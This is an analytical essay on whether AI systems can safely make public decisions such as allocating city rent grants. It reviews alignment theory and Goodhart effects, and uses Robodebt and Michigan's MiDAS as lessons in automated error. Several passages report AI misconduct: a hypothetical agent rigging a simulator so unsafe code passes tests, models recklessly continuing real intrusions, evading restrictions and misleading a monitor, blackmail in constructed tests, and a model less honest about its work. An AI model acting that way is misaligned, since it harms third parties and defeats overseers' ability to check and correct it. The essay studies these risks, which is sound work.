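An AI system might be able to tell which families are in danger. The city fixes the number of grants at 400 and lets the system choose who gets them. In the best case, it finds all 400 families in danger and scores +400. In the worst case, it deliberately picks 400 safe families and scores −400. Fixing the number limits the harm, because a hostile system that could choose how many families to help would pick all 500 safe ones. But if the system has full information, the city could still lose as much as it could gain.

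The designer in the model judges each arrangement by a weighted average of its best and worst cases. The weight on the worst case reflects the designer's caution, not the probability that the system is hostile. A city that gives the worst case a weight of 5/8 would value this arrangement at −100 and exclude the system.

The city can do better by limiting what the system sees. Suppose the files may reveal that a family is certain to be evicted, but never that its chance is below one in three. The city would then leave in evidence like a court summons and remove evidence like a healthy savings account. At most 150 families can be shown as certain to be evicted, because the other 750, at one in three, account for the remaining 250 evictions. The city offers 150 grants. A friendly system gives them to the certain cases and scores +150. A hostile one gives them to other families, but a third of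 those need the help, so it scores 50 − 100 = −50. The weighted average is now +25, so using the system is worthwhile.

How far this protection can go depends on the base rate, the share p of families in the group who would be evicted without help. The city can raise the lowest chance that the files may reveal until it is almost p, but no higher, because the chances have to average p. When p is below one half, even a hostile system then loses only about 1 − 2p for each family it helps, while a friendly one gains 1. With a weight of η on the worst case, relying on the system pays if

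(1 − η) × 1 > η × (1 − 2p), or η < 1/(2(1 − p))

When p is above one half, officers would help everyone by default, and the system is used to identify families who don't need help. The same argument then applies, with p in place of 1 − p. The base rates in this table are those *Friend or Foe* uses for three groups of patients.

| Share who would be evicted without help | What officers do without the system | Loss per family from a hostile system, at the tightest limits | Rely on the system if the weight on the worst case is below |
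|---|---|---|---|
| 4 in 9 | Help nobody | 0.11 | 0.90 |
| 7 in 10 | Help everybody | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| 1 in 10 | Help nobody | 0.80 | 0.56 |

A very cautious city, with a weight of 0.8, would use the system only for the group in which 4 in 9 families are in danger. For that group, the officers' own information barely favours refusing over helping, so a hostile system can't do much worse than they would by guessing. In the group where 9 in 10 families are safe, the officers' simple rule is already right most of the time, and a hostile system could make many bad choices.

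A manager who suspects an officer of helping friends can use the same controls by fixing the number of grants and removing names from the files. These controls may work less well on an AI system. Fudenberg and Liang assume that the designer knows how much the permitted information reveals, but a capable system might infer a family's savings from its address and shopping habits.

Their hostile system is also far worse than David or almost any official. They leave partial alignment for later work, so the cutoffs are too strict for a system whose preferences are only slightly off. The cutoffs are useful to a city that can't rule out something worse.

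### A standard that ignores officials

Some researchers would ask for proof before an AI system decides anything. In *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024) define such a proof and work out what it would require. In their model, each state of society gives every person some level of satisfaction, and a formula combines these levels into social welfare. A policy, which is a rule for choosing actions in every state, is perfectly aligned if it always maximises expected social welfare, with later periods counting for less.

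They then define three weaker standards:

- An approximately aligned policy always achieves expected welfare within a tolerance ε of the best possible.
- A probably approximately aligned policy does so with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small chance of failure.
- A safe policy, again with probability at least 1 − δ, takes only actions after which society can still expect to reach some minimum level of welfare, provided that it is governed as well as possible from then on.

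These definitions are based on results, so preferences close to the public's are not enough to meet them. Ben could fail all of them despite his perfect aims, because his figures were three years old.

Berdoz and Wattenhofer prove that approximately aligned policies exist if someone has a good enough world model, meaning a model that predicts how likely each result of each action is. For every state and every action, the divergence between the true probabilities and the predicted ones must be below

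ε² (1 − γ)⁴ / (8 ΔW²)

Here ΔW is the gap between the best and worst possible welfare, and γ is the discount factor, the value of next period's welfare relative to this period's. If the city accepts a tolerance of 10 percent of the gap and uses a discount factor of 0.95, the limit is 0.01 × 0.05⁴ / 8, or about 8 × 10⁻⁹.

Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, implies that a model that meets this limit never gets the probability of anything wrong by more than about 0.006 percentage points. If a family's true chance of eviction is 10 percent, the model has to estimate it at between 9.994 and 10.006 percent. Checking one such estimate to that precision would take about 90 million similar cases, or 9,000 years of applications in a city that gets 10,000 a year.

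No human government could meet this condition. Finance ministries don't forecast next year's tax receipts to within a few thousandths of a percentage point, let alone the effect of every possible law in every possible situation. Berdoz and Wattenhofer themselves say governments make "educated guesses" because they have more information than they can handle.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a government or an AI system could fail it and still have a policy close to the best possible, even if nobody could prove it. Berdoz and Wattenhofer doubt that their policy could become a main tool for social decisions, because nobody has the model it requires or could confirm that model's accuracy without already knowing the truth. They also assume that people's preferences never change.

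They consider safe policies more practical. Their method takes any AI system and blocks every action that it can't show to be safe using the world model. This tolerates much larger errors. But with a discount factor of 0.95, it blocks every action, leaving the housing money undivided, unless the model's probabilities are known to be right to within about 2.4 percentage points. The limit is tighter if the guaranteed minimum is high enough to be useful.

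Berdoz and Wattenhofer have a serious reason for setting such a strict condition. They point out that people wouldn't trust a human policymaker with hidden motives and no track record either, and that one bad action could do more harm than all the good such a system had done. That argument is strongest for a system that runs a whole government. That broad scope also explains most of the difficulty of meeting their condition, which has to hold for every action in every state, with small errors adding up over a long future.

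A decision-maker is much easier to vouch for when only the next period counts. The same 10 percent tolerance then requires probabilities that are right to within about 2.5 percentage points, and checking a 10 percent chance of eviction that closely takes about 550 cases. A city could come near that standard for emergency rent help if the effects ended within a year, but not for new homes that will stand for 50 years, whether an AI system or its housing office made the choice.

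## Does experience with human agents carry over to more capable ones?

Cities tolerate housing officers whose preferences differ a little from the public's, and usually little harm results. The baseline argument relies on this experience to conclude that the same difference is tolerable in an AI system. That inference is reasonable if the harm depends only on how far the agent's preferences are from the public's. If the harm also depends on what the agent can do, an officer and an AI system with identical preferences could do very different amounts of it.

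### Kings, regents and contracts

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), the economist Robin Hanson found nothing in the research on agents to suggest that more capable agents leave their principals worse off. He was responding to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who feared that people would gradually lose control of society to systems pursuing easily measured goals, such as fewer complaints about crime.

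Agents can earn agency rents, which are extra pay or perks they get because nobody can see everything they know and do. Hanson thinks it plausible that rents and other losses grow roughly in proportion to the value agents produce. Suppose a housing office produces $100 million of benefit and the public loses 20 percent of it, keeping $80 million. The public would keep $160 million if an AI system produced $200 million and the same share was lost. The public would be worse off with the AI system only if more than 60 percent of the $200 million were lost.

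According to Hanson, researchers have found that agents cause more trouble when they can hide what they do, when results are noisy, and when agents can easily coordinate, but not when they are smarter. Most models assume perfectly rational agents, yet the losses are modest. He imagines a twelve-year-old monarch choosing advisers, and doubts that the child would do worse with cleverer ones. He therefore puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks AI systems are a special case.

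The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong replied in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...* (2019) with examples of real child monarchs who were overthrown by the people governing for them. Richard III, the protector of Edward V of England, deposed the boy and probably killed him. The ten-year-old king Athitayawong of Ayutthaya lasted 36 days before his main administrator removed him. Armstrong argues that economists study agents in places where strong institutions punish serious betrayal, so their findings are reassuring only if institutions can also restrain powerful AI systems.

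A list of deposed kings can't show how often advisers betray their rulers. In the comments under Armstrong's reply, one reader suggested comparing child rulers with adult ones. If advisers deposed both equally often, the gap in ability between ruler and adviser would not be the cause. Another reader expected more capable agents to make good outcomes better and bad ones worse, in which case a better average could hide a greater risk of disaster. Hanson's evidence also drew the complaint that a model in which every agent is perfectly rational can't compare clever agents with dull ones.

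In 2020 Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson searched the research and consulted contract theorists, and found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. Most principal-agent models also assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take. They therefore exclude actions the principal never imagined, and can't show that such actions are rare or harmless. Herrmann and colleagues consider a similar assumption, that the principal knows the agent's bias, unrealistic for AI systems.

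A few economists have modelled agents with options that their principals did not foresee, but Carlier and Davidson thought these models taught little because the results follow almost directly from the assumptions. Hanson disagreed in the comments. He wrote that real principals are often unaware of what their agents could do, so if this caused large losses that existing models missed, economists would have good reason to model it. Anyone who expects worse from AI has to argue that the unawareness will differ in type or scale.

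Hanson is right that everyday life offers more evidence than the models do. Most patients benefit from surgery even though they can't list everything a surgeon might do to them. But other surgeons check the surgery, just as engineers rather than villagers measured the gravel in Java's roads. People's good experience with able agents is mostly with agents whom someone equally able could check, so it is weak evidence about a system more capable than anyone in the city, unless another system can check it.

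On this reading, economists have not established whether more capable agents are dangerous or safe. Worry about them is justified only if greater capability somehow makes the same misalignment more harmful.

### Goals that leave something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that an agent trades away things people value when its goal omits them, and show that the damage may appear only after a period of improvement. In their example, a company ranks online content for advertising revenue and engagement quality but ignores diversity and the community's well-being. The overall benefit rises at first, then levels off and falls.

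The same can happen with house repairs. Suppose a city has $6 million for repairs and judges its office by the number of homes repaired. A full repair costs $10,000, of which $4,000 pays for hidden work such as wiring and damp-proofing. Skipping the least useful hidden work does little harm, but each further cut does more. If the office skips a share k of it, suppose each repair is worth 1 − 0.8k² of a full one. The office can then repair

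homes = 6,000,000 ÷ (10,000 − 4,000k)

| Share of hidden work skipped | Homes repaired | Value of each repair | Total value, in full repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 1.00 | 600 |
| A quarter | 667 | 0.95 | 633 |
| Half | 750 | 0.80 | 600 |
| All | 1,000 | 0.20 | 200 |

An officer who finds only a few ways to save money leaves the public slightly better off. If a system with the same goal finds all of them, it reports 1,000 repaired homes but delivers a third of the original benefit. Unlike in Hanson's account, the losses here aren't proportional, because the public's loss grows faster than the office's reported success.

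The example assumes that money is limited, that the amount of hidden work can fall a long way, that the system pursues its goal to the end, and that nobody changes the goal when the first damp walls appear.

Limiting the system's discretion can remove the problem. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if an agent can't affect the things its goal omits, every gain on its goal is a real gain. Nobody can put everything people value beyond a system's control, but limiting its discretion enough may be easy when its job is narrow. If officers set the specification for each repair and the system chooses only which homes to repair, it can't skip the wiring.

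Frequent reviews can also work. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the public keeps gaining if the goal always contains what currently matters most and the system doesn't change the world too much between reviews. The amount of change depends on the system's speed multiplied by the time between reviews, so if a two-year spending plan is short enough for a housing office, a system that changes things 100 times as fast would need a review about once a week, or a speed limit. The proof also assumes the system doesn't waste resources. If it might destroy something valuable for a tiny gain, the only sure protection in their model is to switch it off at once.

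In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) reach a harsher conclusion about extremely capable systems judged only by outcomes. They imagine a coding agent that runs software for a power grid. An agent acting at random would struggle to get a single change accepted. But a very capable agent rewarded for fewer outages might loosen the safety thresholds that trigger shutdowns, then alter the simulator so that its code still passed the safety tests. Engineers could close any one loophole, but there are too many to list in advance.

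Marklund and colleagues prove that a safe goal needs an impractical amount of information, but the basic version of their proof makes the strong assumption that learning how people value one outcome reveals nothing about how they value any other. Anyone who knows that tenants dislike damp bedrooms can guess that they dislike damp kitchens. Marklund and colleagues also consider grouped outcomes, where knowing how people value one outcome reveals exactly how they value the rest of its group but nothing about other groups, and they expect the difficulty to remain. A language model trained on human writing can probably guess between groups too, so the theorem may overstate how hard it is to give such a model a safe goal.

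Marklund and colleagues also prove what they call Goldilocks' Law. Even when people can convey very little about what they want, an agent with some goal and some limited level of capability will do better than acting without information. In the repairs example, the best agent finds about a quarter of the possible cuts. But a city can't use the law to find the best level of capability for a real system.

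### Scores that are rarely but badly wrong

A goal can include everything that matters and still measure it with errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write a score as

M = G + ξ

where G is the true value of an option and ξ is the error. Picking the option with the highest M favours both high value and large positive error. Which of them dominates depends on the error's tail, meaning how quickly larger errors become rarer. A tail is heavy if the chance of an error above a given size falls more slowly than any exponential curve. The familiar bell curve has a light tail.

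Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, compare light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors when the errors are independent of true value. If the errors have a sufficiently light tail and there is no limit on how valuable an option can be, the average true value of the selected options rises without limit as selection gets stricter. If the errors' tail is clearly heavier than that of the true value, the average eventually falls back to what a random choice would give, but no lower.

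Rare spreadsheet mistakes have a similar effect. Suppose a city wants to fund the proposal that would prevent the most evictions, and the true numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 100. Each proposal's score equals its true number, except that in one proposal in 1,000 a mistake adds a random amount in the thousands or millions. Whoever funds the proposal with the highest score will fund one with a mistaken score whenever there is one.

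| Proposals compared | Chance that at least one has a mistake | Evictions prevented by the winner, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 percent | 94 |
| 1,000 | 63 percent | 68 |
| 10,000 | Almost certain | 50 |

An officer with time to read 20 proposals does nearly twice as well as a system that reads 10,000 and uses the same scores. The system's choice from 10,000 is no better than a random pick. If it chose from a random shortlist of 20 instead, it would do as well as the officer. Rejecting every proposal that scores above 100 would work even better, but only because the city knows that 100 is the maximum. Lowering those scores to 100 would not help, because the wrongly scored proposals would then tie for first place.

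The result can be worse than a random choice if errors depend on true value. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) construct a case where the least valuable options tend to have the largest errors. As selection becomes stricter, the true value of the selected options falls to its minimum. Something similar could happen if builders with the weakest projects exaggerated the most.

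Ordinary accuracy tests may not reveal any of this. If ρ is the correlation between score and true value, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that with heavy-tailed errors it can be counterproductive to select a smaller share of candidates than

√(1/ρ² − 1)

For a correlation of 0.99, the lower limit on the share selected is about 14 percent. A city with 400 grants for 10,000 families selects 4 percent, so it would need a correlation of about 0.9992. If the errors follow a bell curve, the limit for a correlation of 0.99 is about one candidate in 50 billion. Two scores can therefore look equally good in a test and behave very differently once a city picks only the top few.

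The rent-help case carries over from officers to AI systems better than the search for proposals does. The city's budget determines how many families get help, so a more capable system doesn't select more strictly than an officer using the same score. But if the system may look for any plan that raises the score, it gets better at finding errors in the score as it becomes more capable.

Nobody knows how heavy the tails are in most scores a government would use. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, and found mostly light tails, though they couldn't search every possible answer. They also think errors in practice depend on true quality, in which case their theorem for light tails would offer no guarantee.

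### What restrains officials besides their aims

Officials also chase targets, but they seldom pursue one to an extreme, partly because their abilities are limited. An officer who wants to steer grants to friends has to alter files one at a time and hope that no colleague notices. A president who diverts road money needs accountants, engineers and supporters to cooperate. An AI system may need much less help, so this restraint weakens as systems improve. A city can partly replace it by limiting what the system can control.

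Officials also share many needs with the public. If a housing minister ruins the city's finances, her own family has to live there. An AI system doesn't need a home, so it has a stake in the city only if its goal gives it one.

In Pinter (2026), *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, the agent has a partial stake. It values its firm's profit, but also a score from some unauthorised task, such as passing a test without solving the problem. It moves computing capacity to that task until

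share of profit expected to survive × profit from one more unit of useful work = score from one more unit of diversion

As the agent diverts more capacity from useful work, that work becomes scarcer and more profitable, which gives the agent a reason to return to it. But diversion also raises the risk of a disaster that would destroy part of everyone's income and leave the agent's score intact. If there is a 20 percent chance of losing half the profit, useful work is worth 10 percent less to the agent, while its score is worth as much as before. The risk therefore gives the agent another reason to divert capacity.

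Pinter asked leading language models for plausible values, and their main estimates implied little diversion for now. The exercise is only exploratory. A housing office also makes no profit that could rise when useful work becomes scarce, so the restraint may be weaker there than in a firm.

Fear of losing their jobs, pensions or freedom restrains officials. People can retrain or shut down an AI system, but that threat deters it only if it has some reason to avoid either outcome. A system with such a reason would also have a motive to hide its mistakes, as a frightened official does, so fear may not be a desirable quality in an AI system.

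Habit and conscience have closer counterparts in AI systems. Many officials follow procedure without calculating what they could gain by breaking it, and some refuse orders they think are wrong. Developers try to train models to behave similarly. Hume would not have relied on officials' consciences. How far a city can rely on the counterpart of conscience in AI systems depends on how those systems behave when the rules get in the way of a task.

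### How current models behave

According to *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), most current AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, meaning goals they would pursue against their users' instructions. That would be an advantage over an official whose cousin could profit from a building contract, but it may not last once agents work for many different people and for other agents.

The 2026 incidents mostly involved a different fault. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, covers four security exercises in which Claude models broke into outside organisations' real systems. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

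Anthropic blamed two kinds of misalignment. The models tended to explain away evidence that the targets were real, and they recklessly kept pursuing the task when this could do harm. Anthropic found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done and no goal beyond the exercise. This looks more like the incomplete goal that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe than like an official stealing for himself, since the models pursued the task they were given and gave too little weight to its effects on other people.

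Something like conscience appeared, but not dependably. One model stopped its attack as soon as it recognised that the target was real. But when Anthropic reran the exercise from points in the record of that run, the model usually carried on. Another model became much less likely to attack when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it.

Such behaviour can be rare overall but common in particular circumstances. TechSpot reports that Anthropic's first review of 141,006 test runs found six runs of this kind, or about one in 23,500. A trial of 300 typical runs would have had about a 1 percent chance of including one. But when Anthropic recreated the conditions of the worst incident, the model involved took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. Two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time, always after correctly stating that the setting was simulated.

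Rates in wider use appear much lower. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's safety findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that monitoring found the model getting round a restriction in fewer than 0.01 percent of its responses. At that rate, a city that used 50 responses for each of 10,000 applications a year could still have up to 50 cases annually. Monitoring also misses some cases. Anthropic found that one type of monitor would have missed the worst of the four incidents, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the target was simulated.

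Models have sometimes acted on motives of their own in constructed tests. Anthropic describes models protecting another model or steering a human colleague against a user's instructions. The company has also reported substantial progress on earlier tests in which models resorted to blackmail. These tests show that an AI system can have aims that conflict with its instructions, but they are a poor guide to how often a housing office would encounter such a system.

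Capability and alignment can evidently improve separately, so a city can't infer one from the other. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI scrapped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* describes a model that was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. It was also less honest about what it had done and more inclined to continue without asking permission. The newer Claude models had moved in the other direction.

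Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told The Wall Street Journal that developers have to balance keeping AI systems within scope against making them give up too easily when a task gets difficult. Managers face the same problem with officers, who may ask about everything or nothing. With an AI system, the city can solve part of this problem by withholding powers such as signing leases. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet, as everyone involved had intended.

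## What changes when one system makes a whole agency's decisions?

A housing officer who misreads an income rule makes mistakes only in her own files, but an AI system that misreads it the same way makes them in every file in the city, even if it is no more capable than she is. In a 2026 commentary on the Emirates' plan, Ramos and Stojmenova Duh object that an AI agent's mistake can affect thousands of people before anyone notices, while a caseworker's hurts one.

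The comparison isn't quite fair, because it sets one mistake against many. An agency with 1,000 caseworkers also makes thousands of mistakes, one file at a time. If a system decides the same files and gets fewer of them wrong, fewer people suffer. Whether scale counts against the system depends on what else changes when it takes over:

total harm = decisions per week × share wrong × harm per error × weeks until stopped

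Halving the share of decisions that are wrong halves the harm only if nothing else changes, and other things often do. When a decision costs almost nothing, an agency can afford to pursue weaker cases, so it makes more decisions and probably gets a larger share of them wrong. If its staff no longer speak to the people affected, they may also take longer to learn that something is wrong. Two benefit agencies, one in Australia and one in Michigan, show how serious these effects can be.

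### Robodebt

Australians on benefits report their earnings every fortnight, while employers give the tax office a figure for a longer period, often the whole year. The Department of Human Services compared the two. *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), a report by Australia's acting Ombudsman, puts the number of mismatches at roughly 300,000 a year. Staff had time to investigate only the 20,000 or so that looked riskiest. An officer checked the file, contacted the person, and asked the employer for details if the mismatch remained.

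The scheme later known as Robodebt left out most of that work. The department asked people to explain the mismatch online. If they didn't, the system spread the employer's figure evenly over the period and treated the result as their earnings for each fortnight.

Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. She earns nothing while on benefits and owes nothing. Her employer reports $26,000 for the year. Averaged over 26 fortnights, that is $1,000 each, so she seems to have hidden $1,000 of income in every fortnight she claimed.

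A Royal Commission, Australia's most formal kind of public inquiry, investigated the scheme. Its overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes a jump from about 20,000 reviews a year to 20,000 letters a week from September 2016, 52 times the old pace. The government later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled another A$1.751 billion in debts. At the old pace, officers would have reviewed about 80,000 files in the four years the scheme ran, so even if they had got every one wrong, they would have wronged far fewer people than the scheme did.

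Some of the 381,000 people had been overpaid, but an average couldn't show whether a particular person had been, or by how much.

A simple comparison of error rates would have missed the problem. Glenn found that about 20 percent of people who had been in contact with the department turned out to owe nothing, the same share as under the old process. But in the 2015 pilots only about 40 percent of people got in touch, and by 27 January 2017 the system had based debts on averages for 76 percent of the people it had dealt with. The 20 percent figure left out the people who hadn't answered, and most of the damage was among them.

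The scheme ran for about 165 weeks after its September 2016 launch, despite warnings. In 2014 government lawyers had advised that averaging income might not comply with the law, which bases benefits on actual fortnightly income. By January 2017 newspapers were reporting many cases of people chased for debts they didn't owe. A tribunal set aside a number of averaged debts, and the department corrected those cases but kept averaging everyone else's income. In 2018 outside solicitors drafted advice that the practice was not permissible, but nobody acted on it. On 19 November 2019 the minister announced the end of debts based only on averages, shortly before the government settled a court case it expected to lose.

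The delay mattered because the department probably billed more than half of the scheme's targets after the problem was public. By late January 2017, the online system had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, and an earlier manual stage had covered about 100,000 mismatches. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh put the total number of people pursued at 433,000, and Eureka Street puts it at 526,000.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official intentionally misled colleagues in another department who were preparing the proposal for Cabinet in 2015, and that another intentionally misled the Ombudsman's office in 2017. Glenn's report then accepted the debts as accurate on the information available to the department, and ministers cited it as proof that the scheme was sound.

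### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a system called MiDAS to look for claimants whose information didn't match their employers'. According to Michigan Public (2015), the agency recorded over 26,000 fraud cases in 2014, more than five times the yearly average. The penalty was four times the alleged overpayment, on top of repayment, so a person accused of wrongly receiving $500 would owe $2,500 before interest.

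Government Technology reports that MiDAS decided cases without human backup from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015, or about 96 weeks. The state later reviewed the fraud findings from this period that nobody had appealed. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results:

| How the agency reached the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
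|---|---|---|
| The computer decided alone | 40,195 | 85 percent |
| The computer began the case and an investigator handled it | 22,589 | 44 percent |

At the rate in the first row, the computer made about 420 findings a week, and the state later reversed about 350 of them. If the agency had stopped using it after eight weeks, the state would have had about 2,800 findings to reverse instead of 34,000.

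The better-known error rate of 93 percent, in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases. In most of the reversed cases behind the 85 percent figure, the person had received too much money but hadn't meant to cheat, so the agency was right about the overpayment and wrong about the fraud.

Investigators seem to have helped, but 44 percent is not a human baseline, because the computer had chosen those cases too and the agency may have sent investigators a different kind of case. Investigators also shared one of the computer's faults. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives an interim count of cases with some staff involvement and traces 72 percent of the reversals to a single practice. The agency had spread people's wages evenly over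 a quarter to show that they were working while they claimed benefits, almost exactly as Robodebt did.

People appealed only about 7 percent of the fraud findings, so appeals didn't stop the system from repeating the same mistake. The state finished its review two years after it stopped the automated decisions. Claimants waited nearly nine years for a $20 million settlement (University of Michigan's Ford School, 2024).

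### What the two cases are evidence of

People designed both schemes, and neither used a modern AI model. The computers applied a few fixed rules that an official with a calculator could have applied. In Australia, staff did this by hand from July 2015 and worked through about 100,000 mismatches before the online system opened a year later. That was already five times the old pace, mostly because they no longer had to ask employers for pay records. Automation then let the department plan for about 783,000 cases in a year.

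So these cases are poor evidence about how often an AI model would make such a mistake. A capable model might have detected that the woman in the example lost her job in July, or it might have averaged her income because somebody instructed it to. The cases are much better evidence that limited staff time had been restricting the damage a bad policy could do, and that officials may not stop a bad policy quickly once that limit is gone.

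Both schemes also tried to take money back, and an agency doing that can always find more people to pursue. But if 10,000 families apply for rent help in a year, there are 10,000 decisions to make, whether officers or an AI system makes them. Automation can't multiply those decisions by 52, although it can change how fast they come.

Suppose a mistake in the city's instructions causes wrong refusals in 5 percent of files, and it takes four weeks for enough complaints to reach a manager. By then, officers who spread the work over the year will have decided about 770 files and wrongly refused 38 families. A system that decided the whole year's files in one afternoon will have wrongly refused 500.

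The city can avoid most of this by releasing the first few hundred decisions and waiting before it releases the rest. In Australia, the department tried its online system on about 1,000 cases in July 2016, but moved to 20,000 letters a week without a proper evaluation. Glenn recommended that any further expansion be gradual.

Delays also harm people. A correct decision next month does not help a family with a court hearing next week, and when an office takes ten weeks to answer, nobody records the resulting harm as an error. The city could decide the urgent cases immediately and hold back the others.

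### Errors that don't cancel

Mistakes can differ in scale, meaning how many there are, and in correlation, meaning whether they happen together. Correlation can matter even when a system makes fewer mistakes than officials do.

Imagine 1,000 officers who each set one family's rent grant. Some give too much and others too little. Let σ² be the variance of each error, meaning its average squared size when errors average out to zero. Let ρ be the correlation between any two errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. To get the variance of the total, add the n separate variances and the n(n − 1) shared terms, each of size ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average error:

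σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

If the officers' errors are independent, ρ is 0 and their average error has a variance of σ²/1,000, because most of the errors cancel. Suppose instead that one AI system sets all 1,000 grants. Its error has a tenth of the variance of an officer's, but it is the same in every file, so nothing cancels and the average error has a variance of σ²/10. The system is much more accurate for every family, yet its average error has 100 times the variance of the officers'.

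The advantage of independent officers disappears quickly if their errors are even slightly related. If a typical officer's error is $100, the figures are:

| Who sets the 1,000 grants | Typical error for one family | Typical error in the total |
|---|---|---|
| Officers with independent errors | $100 | $3,200 |
| Officers whose errors correlate at 0.01 | $100 | $10,500 |
| Officers whose errors correlate at 0.1 | $100 | $31,800 |
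| Officers whose errors correlate at 0.3 | $100 | $54,800 |
| One AI system with fully shared errors | $32 | $31,600 |

Once the officers' errors correlate above about 0.1, the system does better even on the total. That threshold is low for officers in one agency, who follow the same manual, take the same training and answer to the same managers. Michigan's staff, for example, shared the averaging rule. The example also puts the system at a disadvantage, because a real one would make different errors in different files. If its errors correlated at 0.2, it would beat any group of officers whose errors correlated above about 0.02.

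### When correlation matters

For many decisions, the correlation between errors doesn't change the expected harm. A family that gets $32 too little is better off than one that gets $100 too little, whether or not the neighbours' grants are wrong in the same direction. If the harm to each family depends only on its own grant, the city can add up the expected harms and ignore the correlation.

A shared budget is one exception. Suppose the city keeps $10,000 in reserve to cover errors in the 1,000 grants, and the errors follow a bell curve. Independent officers would overspend the reserve less than once in 1,000 years. The AI system would overspend it in about 38 percent of years, and families at the end of the queue might get nothing. The city could cut that risk to 5 percent with a reserve of about $52,000, or it could calculate all the grants before paying any and scale them to fit the budget.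 Either would probably cost less than paying 1,000 officers so that their errors cancel out.

Correlated errors also matter when people apply to several programmes. Suppose 1,000 eligible families each apply to three programmes, and each programme wrongly refuses 10 percent of them, for a total of 300 wrongful refusals. If the programmes make independent mistakes, about 271 families get at least one refusal, but only about one family is refused by all three. If the programmes share a system and make the same mistakes, 100 families are refused by all three.

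Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, call this systemic exclusion, a concern they trace in part to Creel and Hellman (2022). They simulated a job market in which up to 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms had ranked applicants at random, fewer than 1 percent would have got no interviews. When each firm used a language model chosen at random from a set of 20, about 20 percent got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuited to the job, so they weren't necessarily all treated unjustly. But the result suggests that a person rejected by one model can't count on an independent judgment from another.

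Sharing an algorithm can hurt the organisations that use it too. In theoretical work cited by Kim and colleagues, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) found that employers who share an algorithm can end up worse off because they become less likely to hire the best applicants. Suppose two housing charities each try to find the families in most danger. With separate methods, each misses 20 percent of them, but if the misses are independent, together they miss only 4 percent. A shared system that misses 10 percent is more accurate than either charity's own method, but it leaves more than twice as many families with no help.

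In the simulated job market, firms did worst at hiring the strongest applicants when they all used one randomly chosen model. They did best with the newest models from different companies, whose greater accuracy made up for their errors being more alike than those of randomly chosen models. Applicants who got jobs were more likely to get one they wanted when firms shared a model, because the same people received several offers and could choose. That benefit doesn't carry over well to rent help, where giving one family three grants while another gets none is a failure of allocation.

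Shared failure also does more harm when there is no fallback. If each of 1,000 officers is away 1 percent of the time, about ten are missing on a normal day and their colleagues cover for them. If one system is down 1 percent of the time, the average loss of working time is the same, but all decisions stop for three or four days a year. People can usually wait a few days for rent help, but not for emergency shelter in January.

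### Do different models make different mistakes?

A city can get variety back by buying several models and taking a vote, but only if the models tend to be wrong about different things.

Kim and colleagues measured how often two models that both get a question wrong choose the same wrong answer. On one set of multiple-choice questions, with 71 models, this happened 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if the models had picked wrong answers at random. On another set, with 349 models, it happened 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had made them.

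The researchers also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted jobs, and measured the models' errors against their own ratings. The errors correlated at about 0.65. This correlation is between different models rating the same résumé, whereas the officers' correlation above was between different files. The same formula applies, with n as the number of models. Averaging 20 models would cut the variance by 95 percent if their errors were independent, but cuts it by only a third at a correlation of 0.65. The true correlation may be lower, because any mistake in the researchers' own rating would look like an error that every model shared.

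*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models scored 84.3 percent, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but voting couldn't identify which one.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found signs of shared mistakes between GPT-4.1 and several Claude models, and the models were often confident when they made them. The comparison covered only 46 questions, and the overlap in wrong answers could be due to chance. Even so, nobody has established that a city can treat agreement between two suppliers' models as confirmation.

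Having one system make all of an agency's decisions also affects who can check it. Kim and colleagues found that a model used to grade other models gives too much credit to those less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake.

None of these measurements covers housing officers, who may also share many mistakes if they trained in the same office. A city could compare officers with models by giving several of each the same past cases and having an independent panel decide the right answers.

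### Cheating that spreads between agents

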